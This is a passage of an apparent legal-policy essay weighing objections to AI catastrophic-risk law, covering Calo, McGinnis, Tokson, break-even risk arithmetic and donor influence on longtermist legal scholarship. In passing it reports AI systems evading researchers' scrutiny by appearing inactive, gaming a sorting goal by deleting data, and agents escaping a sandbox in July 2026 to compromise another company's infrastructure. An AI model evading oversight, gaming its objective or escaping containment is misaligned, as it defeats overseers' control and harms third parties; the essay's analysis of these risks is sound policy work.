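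The effects on competition will become measurable as the laws come into force. If the rules keep small companies out, some developers will probably stay just below a threshold by training models with slightly less computing power than the law covers or by delaying growth past $500 million in revenue. Investors will probably also become less willing to fund new frontier developers in places with such laws. If neither happens, the licensing argument fails for this kind of law, though it might still succeed against an actual licence.

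The strongest evidence would be a scholar's position on a rule that hurts a company the scholar has worked for or written with. O'Keefe's former employer opposed SB 1047 and later asked for relief from state laws. The proposed federal moratorium would have provided that relief, but the institute where O'Keefe now directs research argued against it. One example can't settle the matter, but an institute captured by the industry would have been more likely to stay quiet.

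## The objection that the premises are speculative

A law against AI catastrophes could be a waste of effort even if industry had no influence on it, because the catastrophes might never happen. Ryan Calo and John McGinnis both consider human extinction from AI improbable. Calo concludes that regulators should deal with the harms AI already causes, while McGinnis concludes that officials who tried to prevent extinction would do damage, because they couldn't recognise which research threatened to cause it.

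### Calo on the path to extinction

In Undark, Calo described two ways that signatories of the 2023 statement seemed to imagine the end of humanity. In one, an AI system becomes conscious and deliberately kills everyone. In the other, which he found slightly more plausible, people give AI control of infrastructure, defence and markets, and a series of unforeseen events then destroys civilisation. He called the risk "low" and saw "no obvious path" from the models of the time, which predicted the next word, sound or pixel, to a system that could form hostile intent or get round every attempt to contain it.

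A low risk can still justify strong precautions if the possible harm is severe. A 1 percent chance that a bridge will collapse today is a good reason to close it. Calo called the risk "low" but gave no figure, so he could have meant one in a hundred or one in a hundred million. He may not have needed a figure for his main argument, which was about opportunity cost, but a legislator deciding whether to pass a law on catastrophic risk needs at least a rough one.

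The lack of an obvious path is also weak evidence because AI keeps surprising people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite forecasts from August 2021 of how well AI would do on four tests by June 2022. Two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent confidence ranges.

Many of the dangers that legal scholars write about don't require AI to be conscious or hostile. The AI system in Kolt's example cuts off power to water-treatment plants because somebody specified its goal badly. Neither of Calo's scenarios involves a person using AI to design a pathogen, although bioterrorism is one of the main concerns of the Lawfare agenda. Somebody could share all of Calo's doubts about hostile machines and still want developers to check whether their models would help a terrorist. His doubts count most against work that depends on the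 possibility of misaligned AI killing everyone, and even the article on systemic regulation, which includes that possibility among its concerns, calls it unlikely.

### McGinnis on what regulators can know

McGinnis considers the case against regulating AI for existential risk "overwhelming". In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), he argues that regulators couldn't tell which lines of research endanger humanity, partly because the dangers are neither imminent nor probable, so their rules would hold back useful work. National rules might also help rogue states threaten well-run democracies. He thinks an international agreement wouldn't solve this, because it is difficult or impossible to verify that nobody in another country is doing forbidden research. He would subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, which would also build up knowledge of the dangers.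 He had also recommended government support for safe AI in 2010.

Regulators can sometimes test a finished model instead of judging a line of research. By questioning a model, an official may discover that it helps people make pathogens, even if the official couldn't have predicted which experiments would lead to such a model. Testing works only for dangers that testers think of and that appear before release, but it avoids much of McGinnis's objection.

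His objection is much stronger against bans on particular research. Arbel and colleagues, for instance, recommend restricting or banning AI that improves itself recursively. According to Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026), an essay from LawAI, engineers at some leading companies report that existing AI systems write most of the code used to create the next ones. An official enforcing a ban would have to decide where ordinary programming with AI ended and forbidden self-improvement began.

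McGinnis's own remedy has a similar problem, because a government that can't identify dangerous research will also struggle to identify the safe research it is supposed to subsidise. He could answer that a bad grant wastes only the money, while a bad prohibition also loses whatever the research would have produced. That is usually true, but a subsidy for "safe" AI could speed up work that turns out to be dangerous.

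Whether national rules help rivals depends on the type of danger. If a hostile state might use AI to build better weapons, slowing down American companies could make things worse. If developers might lose control of their own systems, each developer that takes more care removes some of the risk, whatever the others do. Suppose American companies account for 80 percent of that risk and everyone else for 20 percent. A rule that cuts the American part by a quarter reduces the total by a fifth, if it doesn't drive work abroad. If it drove so much work abroad that the foreign part doubled, the total would stay the same.

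Winter and Bullock's position on this is close to McGinnis's. They doubt that restricting innovation in liberal democracies would make catastrophe less likely in the long run, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states.

McGinnis is right that research is hard to verify, because a small team can do it in any office. Very large training runs need enormous data centres, which are easier to find, so a treaty limiting those runs would be easier to verify. But it might miss many capable models trained in smaller runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model behind R1, the advanced reasoning system it released in January 2025.

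Other free-market scholars reach similar conclusions about AI regulation in general. In *The Folly of AI Regulation*, Yun (2024) argues that a rule can prevent a particular harm and still leave society worse off if it slows innovation. This argument doesn't depend on whether the harm is speculative, so it also applies to the rules on present harms that Calo wants.

### Tokson and the forecasters

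The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance of extinction from AI. There are no past cases to count, and no theory for calculating the risk as physics allows for asteroid impacts. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement and vary enormously. They also argued that a democratic government must be able to justify its restrictions to the people who bear them, and shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They wanted governments to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

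In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, published that September, Tokson (2024) replied that the principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He has a point, since planning rules, drug laws and many taxes restrict people who have reasonable objections to them. He also argued that governments needn't calculate a danger precisely before acting, and that forecasters have more evidence to work from than Narayanan and Kapoor claim.

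He divides extinction by AI into three steps. Somebody builds an AI system with general abilities beyond those of humans, the system does not share human goals, and it displaces humanity as humans have displaced other species. Each step has some precedent. AI already beats people at chess and Go. One system trained to sort data quickly deleted the data because that was quickest, and another learned to appear inactive to avoid researchers' scrutiny. Since humans came to dominate the planet, other species have died out 100 to 1,000 times faster than before. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step from such cases and multiply the results.

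Shulman and Thornley use a calculation of this kind by the philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of human-level AI within a century at 50 percent, and the chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe at 20 percent, which gives an overall risk of 10 percent.

Multiplying the steps also compounds the errors. If the right figure for each of Tokson's three steps could be anything from 10 to 90 percent, the product could be anything from 0.1 to 73 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had also dismissed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as uninformative about whether anyone would build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A system that hides its activity from researchers is better evidence than either, since it is a small example of losing control, but it is far from enough to support a reliable percentage.

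Tokson also relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction, or something equivalent, at 10 percent or more. Other groups have given lower figures. The median answer in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers was 5 percent. That year, the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among "superforecasters", people trained in methods that work well for predicting geopolitical events. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

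So Tokson overstates how much experts agree. But his argument requires only a more than trivial risk, and most of these answers indicate one.

### Regulating without reliable numbers

Tokson's main reply is that policymakers have long acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without being able to quantify the risks precisely. He concedes that AI is currently more uncertain than any of these.

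Officials can count past pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley work from a rate of about one a century as bad as COVID-19, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year. As they point out, this case for preventing pandemics doesn't require a forecast of anything unprecedented. Climate scientists have no past episodes of man-made warming to count, but they have a well-tested physical theory and more than a century of temperature records. They disagree about how much warming to expect, but almost all agree that carbon dioxide causes it.

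Genetic modification is the closest of Tokson's precedents to AI, because scientists and officials acted before the technology had caused a disaster. American biologists suspended some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and federal guidelines two years later required strict containment. Officials relaxed the guidelines over the following years as experience accumulated. Tokson could fairly call this a sensible way to treat a new technology, and McGinnis could fairly respond that the original fears were exaggerated and the restrictions had drawbacks.

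Governments do regulate under uncertainty, but not always well. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping and was made mostly obsolete by the personal computer almost as soon as Congress passed it. They also think excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing pollution from other fuels. If so, regulators gave too much weight to the risk of a rare accident compared with the deaths pollution was causing every day.

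Officials could make the same mistake with the worst-case rule, maximin, which Tokson recommends here too. Maximin also gives no answer if every option could end in the same disaster. Winter and Bullock observe that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. If unregulated AI could kill everyone, but so could an engineered virus that better AI would have stopped, the worst outcomes are equally bad and the regulator has to ask which is more likely.

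Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers estimated that the benefits it blocked outweighed the harms it prevented, even though both are uncertain. This is reasonable, but it means officials can't avoid using numbers entirely.

### How likely a catastrophe would have to be

When officials can't estimate a probability, they can work out how high it would need to be for a rule's benefits to equal its costs. Suppose a rule on frontier AI costs the United States $10 billion a year and reduces by a tenth the yearly probability of a catastrophe that would kill all 330 million people in the country.

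American regulators value such reductions by what people will pay to lower their own risk of death slightly. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million per life for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $13.7 million for 2024. At the newer figure, 330 million lives are worth about $4,686 trillion. The calculation is:

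Break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × value of the lives)

= $10 billion ÷ (0.1 × $4,686 trillion)

= about 1 in 47,000 a year

With the 2024 figure, the break-even point is about 1 in 45,000. Nobody would have to pay the total value of the lives, which is far more than the country could afford. The rule costs each American about $30 a year. At the break-even point, it reduces each person's yearly chance of dying by about 1 in 470,000, and the official figure implies that Americans would each pay about $30 for that reduction. The calculation leaves out foreigners and everyone not yet born, so it doesn't rely on longtermism.

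The threshold is low enough to help those who want regulation. An American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is about 1 in 8,000, nearly six times the threshold. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent by 2100, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year. They were much less worried than the AI experts, but their estimate is still above the threshold. The rule could therefore be worth having even if Calo is right that the risk is low.

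The threshold of 1 in 47,000 also helps the sceptics, because no data can show whether the true probability is above or below it. Even if the risk stayed constant, it would take about 140,000 years without a catastrophe to rule out a probability that high with 95 percent confidence. The few years in which powerful AI has existed can't settle a disagreement between someone who thinks the annual risk is one in a million and someone who thinks it is one in a thousand.

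Forecasters' track records don't show whether their estimates of extinction risk are accurate either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same figures but never goes below 1 percent. By one standard scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the second was worse. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections could therefore overestimate the risk of extinction a thousandfold without anyone being able to tell.

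The result also depends heavily on the rule's cost and on how much of the risk it removes:

| Yearly cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% | 1 in 47,000 |
| $10 billion | 1% | 1 in 4,700 |
| $100 billion | 10% | 1 in 4,700 |
| $100 billion | 1% | 1 in 470 |
| $1 trillion | 1% | 1 in 47 |

Calo's objection is about the probability, while most of McGinnis's is about the first two columns. If regulators can't identify dangerous research, a rule might remove 1 percent of the risk, or none. If the rule helps a rogue state take the lead, it might increase the risk, and then no probability would justify it. If the rule delays new medicines and other products, its cost includes their value, which could be far more than $10 billion.

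A rule that cost $10 billion and removed 1 percent of the risk would be worth its cost on the AI experts' median forecast (about 1 in 2,600 a year), but not on the superforecasters'. The rule in the last row would be worth its cost only if the chance of catastrophe by 2100 were at least about 80 percent. McGinnis's doubts about regulators are therefore a more serious problem for AI safety law than Calo's doubts about extinction. A supporter can answer Calo by pointing out how small a probability is enough, but to answer McGinnis they have to show that a particular rule would work.

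Shulman and Thornley's own analysis has the same weakness. They consider a set of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume the measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Even at $7 million per life, and with future benefits discounted at 7 percent a year, that would be worth $646 billion. But the 0.1 figure is a judgement, which they defend by asking readers to imagine a great many worlds like this one. They say it is plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They also call their estimates for AI the most speculative of the three. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy when the analysis came out as a working paper in 2024.

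They propose modest measures against AI disasters, up to $10 billion over the decade for research on safety and governance. By their method, that spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. McGinnis might not object, since paying for safety research is close to what he recommends. The arithmetic is a better argument for such grants than for licences, because a grant doesn't stop anyone from selling a useful product.

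### Preparing without a forecast

Winter and Bullock try to avoid relying on a forecast of catastrophe. They assume a real possibility that "transformative" AI, which would change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. They say that justifying this assumption is beyond the scope of their essay. Critics of speculative premises can fairly object to that omission, since the rest of the argument depends on the assumption.

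Their proposals are much less speculative. They want governments to hire experts, test models, protect whistleblowers, collect information from developers and help developers guard against theft. They would delay heavier restrictions until the need is clear, and they reject a licensing system that would allow only AI already proven safe. If transformative AI never arrived, most of this preparation would be redundant, and the main loss would be taxpayers' money. On licensing, at least, an institute that grew with longtermist funding is more cautious about regulation than Tokson and his co-authors.

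Winter and Bullock are less cautious about the budget. They argue that governments should be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money" on preparation, and that even a 5 percent chance of some good effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. Whether it would depends on the size of the effect. If a $100 billion programme had a 5 percent chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe by a thousandth, and we counted only American lives, it would be worth the money only if the probability of catastrophe were above 40 percent a year. Winter and Bullock would also count the benefits of managing AI well, which could be large, but they would still need some estimate of those benefits before spending the money.

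Winter and Bullock are more careful about emergency powers, which they deliberately leave out of their proposals. Scholars of AI governance spent years working on such powers because a government might need to act very quickly if a developer lost control of a system. But Winter and Bullock think the American government now appears to be abusing wartime powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract dispute. A power created for a disaster that may never happen can be used for other purposes in the meantime, which is a drawback of any such law.

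### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026) reports that within a few weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. At an event on the subject in August, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said the issues had "moved from theoretical to urgent in a matter of weeks".

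Calo was right about containment. In 2023 he saw no obvious path to a system that could evade every effort to contain it. The agents evaded some of those efforts at one of the companies best placed to make them work, and harmed another company in the process. An agent can do this without being conscious or hating anyone. The breach doesn't show that Calo misjudged the models of 2023, but his description of them is now a poor guide to what AI can do. His 2026 interview about his new book doesn't mention extinction, so it doesn't indicate whether he would still call the risk low.

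The July breach is much weaker evidence about extinction. To kill everyone, AI agents would have to escape, stay out of human control, gain the means to kill billions of people and defeat every attempt to stop them. The breach is direct evidence only about escape. After the breach, Hugging Face was still in business, and one of its managers gave a technical presentation at LawAI's event.

How much the breach should change someone's estimate depends on what they believed before. Suppose a sceptic had thought there was a 10 percent chance that agents would ever escape, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that an escape would lead to extinction. Her estimate of extinction from an escape was then 1 in 10,000. Now that agents have escaped, it rises to 1 in 1,000 if she keeps the second figure the same. Someone who had been 90 percent sure that agents would escape would hardly change his estimate. The sceptic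 might also decide that escapes are less dangerous than she had thought, since this one killed nobody, or that developers will now improve their security.

Experts may therefore go on disagreeing. The tournament and survey forecasts date from 2022, so they do not account for the breach. But the tournament's organisers reported that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. A later study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview that had little to do with AI.

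More incident reports would provide better evidence than more opinions. Arnold called for mandatory reporting, with the power to investigate serious cases, because he thought the companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Astronomers use a similar method for asteroids. They have never seen one destroy civilisation, but they can estimate how often a large one should hit from the thousands of small impacts they have recorded. If AI incidents costing $1 million happened 100 times a year, and each tenfold increase in cost made incidents a tenth as frequent, we would expect a $10 billion incident about once a century.

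An estimate of this kind would help insurers, and courts applying something like Weil's formula for punitive damages. It would be much less reliable for extinction, which is far more severe than anything in the records and might happen in a different way. AI also changes quickly, unlike the physics of asteroids, so a count of what agents did in 2026 could be out of date within a year or two.

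## The objection that donors and a shared worldview shape the work

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past cases, so the research depends heavily on the judgement of the people doing it. Donors help decide who those people are. If a few foundations that already fear AI pay for most of the work, the published results may lean towards their view, even if every researcher is honest and nobody has told them what to write.

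Few legal academics have raised this objection to legal scholarship in print. Ryan Calo's remark about labs willing to use longtermist language comes closest, but he meant computer science labs. Most people who raise the objection work in politics, journalism or other academic fields, and most are talking about advocacy groups.

Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, for example, said in 2025 that public distrust of AI was manufactured. He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has listed hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of the groups' money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, including Dustin Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn and FTX's Sam Bankman-Fried. She estimates that these donors have spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. The known longtermist grants to UCLA, the Legal Priorities Project and the Vista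 Institute total a little over $4 million, less than half a percent of that amount.

Weiss-Blatt also points to a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, whose stated purposes included "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. A law professor with a grant like that would find it awkward to publish a dissent. None of the legal grants with a publicly stated purpose describes a similar aim.

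Other critics think donors don't need to ask for agreement, because they can fund people who already agree with them. The philosopher Alice Crary argues in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* that effective altruism attracts money because it fits the political and economic systems behind the suffering it tries to relieve. The political scientist Daniel Drezner expects scholars of existential risk to gravitate towards rich technologists such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and to avoid challenging them, unless philanthropic foundations offer an alternative, so his argument also supports foundation funding.

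### How money works without instructions

A donor can influence a field just by paying for research on some questions and not others. Suppose 100 law professors each write one article a year on AI, and 20 of them write about catastrophe. A donor then pays for research assistants and time off teaching so that those 20 can write three articles a year each. Articles on catastrophe rise from 20 percent of the total to 43 percent, even though no professor has changed their mind.

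In 2022, for example, the Legal Priorities Project held a writing competition on how cost-benefit analysis could account for existential and catastrophic risks. The entries were anonymous, the project's staff did not review them, and the judges included a Harvard law professor and a retired government economist. The project therefore had little control over who won. The two second prizes went to Daniel Farber and Michael Livermore, established professors whose careers hardly depended on the result. But the project had chosen the question, and a scholar who thought that agencies already worried too much about rare disasters would have had little reason to enter.

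Money also affects who gets trained. The project wanted its summer institute that year to reach people who were new to its ideas. Newcomers made up most of the applicants but only 14 of the 35 participants. About 3.5 percent of newcomers got a place, compared with about 30 percent of other applicants. The more experienced applicants may have written better applications because they knew the subject, but most places still went to people who were not new to the ideas.

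Hiring was more selective. The Legal Priorities Project received 79 applications for four senior research posts in 2022, including 38 from full, associate or assistant professors, and made one offer. It said its main difficulty was finding senior researchers who already knew about longtermism or existential risk. People who have spent years on longtermism have usually done so because they found it persuasive, and those who studied it and rejected it are less likely to apply. Preferring candidates who know the subject is therefore more likely to select for a shared worldview here than at an employment law centre.

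Donors may also influence an organisation's plans through advice. The project started its summer institute partly because a survey by Open Philanthropy, which later became a donor, had found that in-person events were good at getting people involved. That was a sensible reason, and Open Philanthropy didn't need to ask for the event.

Access to officials matters too. John Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024) describes an internal plan in which the project worked backwards from a distant goal, safeguarding humanity's long-term potential, to the steps it could take now. One series of steps began with building relationships with policy organisations, continued with encouraging affiliates to take policy jobs, and ended with policymakers valuing research on existential risk. By August 2026 the project's successor, LawAI, had some of those relationships. It held its event on escaped AI agents jointly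 with a centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam gave the keynote (LawAI 2026). A professor without an institute could write an equally good analysis of the escapes, but would probably have a harder time getting a member of Congress to hear it.

Researchers may also censor themselves. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a researcher on AI and biosecurity complains, anonymously "to avoid losing funding", that much of Washington takes existential risk from AI for granted. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, considered publishing their own criticism of the field anonymously. In a post about their paper *Democratising Risk*, they asked why other members of the effective altruism movement wouldn't criticise the movement in public. They wanted it to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistleblowers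 and rely less on technology billionaires. None of these people was writing about law. A donor might not mind the criticism that a researcher is afraid to publish, but readers still lose that criticism if the researcher stays silent.

This matters more for existential risk than for most causes because donors get little feedback. A charity that gives out mosquito nets can count malaria cases. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, observe that some of the dangers from AI may appear only in the future, so there is little evidence of which strategies work. Donors who can't measure results have to ask people they trust, who may share their worldview. Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", which they attribute partly to the influence of the rationalists, an online community that prizes quantitative reasoning. They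 add that rationalists also value inconvenient truths.

### Bliss's study of the Legal Priorities Project

Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, has written the fullest account of these lawyers and, he says, the first empirical one. Over three years he interviewed 53 people who worked full-time across 18 organisations, attended more than 20 conferences and workshops, and reviewed forums, reports and other online material. For five months in 2021 and 2022 he also did an ethnography of the Legal Priorities Project. He joined the group, observed 59 online meetings, took detailed notes on how members behaved, and read internal documents.

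The project gave him this access, and his university paid for the study through a research professorship. He writes that he became active in strategy discussions, that he generally agrees existential risk matters, and that his good relations with the group probably influenced some of his interpretations. He also invited participants to comment on a draft. The project, where he spent his year in residence, counted *Existential Advocacy* among its own papers in its 2022 report. Although he discloses his sympathies, his author note thanks the project for access without mentioning the residency.

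Bliss says that public criticism of the movement rests on a "very shallow and deeply inaccurate view" of it and usually doesn't consider its lawyers at all. He was referring mainly to press and social media commentary, which grew harsher after FTX collapsed and portrayed existential risk as a fantasy of billionaire donors. He doesn't say that the criticisms are all wrong. He spent years with people in the movement and found them thoughtful about poverty and disease, which is good evidence against criticism of their motives. But it doesn't answer Calo's point about opportunity cost, which applies whatever their motives are.

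His main finding is that the lawyers choose their work in an unusual way. Most activist lawyers start with a cause they care about or a community that asks for help. The Legal Priorities Project instead started by comparing the world's problems on their importance, their neglect by others and the chance of making progress. It first favoured work on engineered pandemics, because it thought lawsuits over unsafe laboratories might help, and moved towards AI when it saw more opportunities for legal action there. Before commenting on a United Nations declaration on future generations, the staff debated at length what would happen if they did nothing and what else they could do with the time.

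This method makes donor influence hard to detect, because both the method and several of the donors come from effective altruism. A lawyer using it would probably score hiring discrimination low for neglect, since many lawyers already work on it. A donor using it would also decline to fund that work. If the lawyer takes the donor's money to study AI catastrophes, the grant may have changed how much work she does without changing her view of what matters. The shared worldview would have shaped her research before she applied for the grant.

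### Accountability to people who cannot reply

Lawyers for a cause sometimes have different goals from the people they are trying to help. Bliss cites the legal scholar Derrick Bell, who criticized civil rights lawyers for fighting for racially integrated schools when Black families in the South cared more about the quality of the education. Unlike those families, people who haven't been born yet can't object, and they may never exist.

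The lawyers Bliss studied worried about this a good deal. At one meeting he suggested names for their idea of accountability, including "astronomical value accountability", after the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They disliked it, partly because it implied strong longtermism, which most of them were uncertain or sceptical about. One member proposed "internal accountability", because with no client to correct them, they would have to rely on the integrity of their own moral reasoning and their commitment to doing as much good as possible. Some said they didn't represent future people at all, because a representative must be able to receive instructions.

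They thought that everyone, including future people, wants to survive and have their basic needs met, and that future people would want the present generation to avoid irreversible decisions so that later ones can make their own. The second idea resembles LawAI's current theme of "radical optionality". Both are good reasons to prevent extinction, but they are less useful for deciding how much to give up for a small reduction in risk. Someone born in 2150 would want humanity to have survived, but might also want medicines that a slower AI industry would not have discovered.

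Most participants also felt accountable to people alive now. One disagreed, and told Bliss that following the values of "present humans" might be "almost irresponsible", given how badly people judge unlikely events and distant interests. Others pointed out that an AI catastrophe would kill people who already exist and would probably harm the poor most. Some also weighed their spending against present needs. They estimated that the $5,000 cost of an event about future generations could have saved a child from a preventable illness, so the event needed to justify the expense.

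Bliss's discussion of accountability leaves out the donors. A client can dismiss a lawyer and voters can remove a legislator, but future people can do nothing about an institute that serves them badly. Its donors can stop funding it, so in practice they are the people best able to hold it to its promises. If they share its blind spots, nobody with comparable power is likely to notice. The Legal Priorities Project wanted more varied funding but said this was hard to find for work on neglected subjects.

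### Who takes part

Bliss describes the wider community as disproportionately white, male and educated at elite universities, with too few people from the Global South. He cites surveys of effective altruists in which 87 percent identified only as white in 2019 and 76 percent in 2020, while about 71 percent were men in both years. The Legal Priorities Project was more international than most organisations in that community. About a dozen people attended its staff meetings, and their nationalities and legal training spanned Africa, Australia, Europe and the Americas.

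He suggests that people from privileged backgrounds may understand present suffering less and so turn more readily to the problems of future generations. That is plausible, but he didn't test it, and he notes that global health and poverty still received the most money from effective altruists. He argues for diversity partly on practical grounds. People who have lived under oppressive governments, for example, may know things about permanent dictatorship that Oxford philosophers don't.

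Participants in international policy work told Bliss that some diplomats from the Global South resisted proposals on existential risk. The diplomats thought the proposals would take attention from their own countries' problems, and they distrusted the rich countries where the theories came from. The concern about attention is Calo's objection on an international scale. The distrust is harder to answer with better arguments because it concerns the people making the arguments.

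One response was to teach the subject in the Global South. A Kenyan member of the project led an eleven-week fellowship for around sixty law students in Nairobi. He told Bliss that some of them at first found longtermism "almost ridiculous" when their country faced poverty, hunger and corruption. By the end, according to his own survey, their minds had "changed drastically", and they rated people in the far future as the group most deserving of concern. Several later took jobs related to existential risk.

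The students may have found the arguments convincing once they understood them. They may also have been telling a teacher what he hoped to hear, and there was no comparison group that had spent eleven weeks studying another subject, such as anti-corruption law. Either way, including people from more countries doesn't necessarily widen the range of opinions. If the students had come to doubt longtermism and the project had hired some of them anyway, that would have been stronger evidence of openness.

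### Dissent in private and in public

Bliss was most struck by how much the lawyers questioned their own views. Members often asked for a round of counterarguments in meetings, and distrusted anyone who sounded too certain. The project surveyed its staff about whether they were critical enough of each other's work, and some other organisations in the movement paid prizes for the best criticism of their priorities. Bliss thought this willingness to question assumptions went far beyond what he was used to in universities. One researcher, whose job description included "advancing longtermism", told him this meant looking for the truth whether or not it favoured longtermism.

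The same people were also very kind to each other, and meetings began with a round of sharing achievements and gratitude. Bliss thinks the kindness made disagreement easier, though one participant worried that people might become too nice to object. Cremer and Kemp's account is less flattering, but both could be accurate, because a group can welcome arguments about how to rank pandemics and AI while making it risky to say that its donors have too much power.

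Doubts expressed in a meeting may not reach the officials who use the research, either. Several participants said they talked less about uncertainty with policymakers, who tend not to like it. Any advocate might do this, but a legislator reading the resulting memo wouldn't know how unsure its authors were.

Published disagreement is better evidence of independence because anyone can check it. Gabriel Weil and three other scholars of AI risk have argued publicly over whether tort law or regulation should come first. Kevin Frazier, who co-wrote the 2024 research agenda on AI safety with seven others, argued in 2025 with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute that Congress should preempt state AI laws. LawAI raised legal objections to the federal moratorium that would have done so. Despite this disagreement, Frazier now hosts *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from Lawfare and the University of Texas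 law school, with Alan Rozenshtein, a visiting senior fellow at LawAI.

These disputes are mostly about what the law should do. The harder test of donor influence is whether someone who depends on longtermist money would publish an article concluding that the risk from AI is too small to justify special laws, and would then get another grant.

### The comparison with industry money

Technology companies have paid for legal research on a similar scale. Google gave $2 million to Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society in 2006, somewhat more than Open Philanthropy later gave UCLA. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had helped finance hundreds of academic papers on policy questions that affected it. The payments ranged from $5,000 to $400,000, and some of the professors hadn't disclosed them, according to the Journal. In 2020 the New York Times reported that Google,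 Amazon and Qualcomm were funding the Global Antitrust Institute at George Mason University's law school. The institute ran courses for foreign competition officials and recommended restraint in enforcing antitrust law.

A company's interest in a paper's conclusion is easier to see than a foundation's. Google keeps more money if antitrust officials leave it alone, while a foundation gains no revenue when a legislature requires developers to test their models. However, a donor who believes humanity's survival is at stake may care about the conclusion at least as much as a company does, and may be more confident that influencing it is right. A law centre can also take money from several companies that want different rules, whereas a centre that relies on longtermist foundations has donors who mostly share an outlook.

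Longtermist donors were once more open than industry donors because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. That advantage shrank in 2024, when most of LawAI's income came from donors who have not been publicly identified. Anyone who thinks an antitrust article should disclose Google's funding in its first footnote should want the same rule for an article on AI licensing, and critics with industry funding should follow it too.

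### Testing for influence

Full disclosure would make influence easier to investigate. For each article, a journal could ask who paid, how much, for what purpose, and whether the donor saw a draft. It could also ask about unpaid affiliations, which would have covered Bliss's residency. Institutes could publish the same information about their general budgets. The Legal Priorities Project offered major donors and close collaborators a private version of its 2022 report with confidential updates. Charities often do this, and some of the updates may have concerned sensitive staff matters, but donors still knew things about the work that other readers didn't.

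Researchers would have to compare funded and unfunded work on the same question to learn whether the money changed anything, because disclosure doesn't show this. Such comparisons exist in medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies. Legal scholarship has no equivalent of a trial result, but readers who didn't know who had funded the articles could score them on, for instance, how strongly they recommend licences for frontier AI.

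The few articles that can be compared don't show a simple pattern of donor influence. Winter and Bullock, writing for an institute that grew with longtermist money, are more cautious about licensing than Arbel, Tokson and Lin, who report no longtermist grant. But the two groups of authors differ in many ways besides funding, so two articles can't establish whether donors shaped the work.

LawAI's fellowships would allow a fairer comparison. Far more people apply than the institute can accept, so some of those it rejects must be almost as good as the weakest it accepts. A researcher could follow both groups for five years. If the fellows wrote more about catastrophe but reached much the same conclusions as the rejected applicants who wrote about it, the money would have changed their subject but not their opinions. If the fellows also came to rate the risk much higher, critics could fairly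 say that the fellowship had changed their minds, though it might have done so with good arguments.

The collapse of FTX cut off some grants suddenly, which might have offered another test, but ChatGPT appeared in the same month and changed everyone's interest in AI, including that of people who had lost no grants. The next large change in funding may be an increase. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, one speaker expects historically large growth in the speed and scale of giving to AI safety. Researchers who want to know how that money affects legal scholarship should record what law professors think about AI before the money arrives.

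## Where the two sides agree

Someone who distrusts longtermist donors may still want the laws that scholars with longtermist funding propose. The critics and the scholars who study catastrophic risk agree on some points about how to compare risks and which legal tools to use. In 2025 and 2026, several of them also opposed the same federal attempts to override state AI laws. But people who agree on one of these issues may disagree on another. Kevin Frazier, for example, has written on AI safety law but supports federal preemption of state AI laws.

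### Putting the risks on one chart

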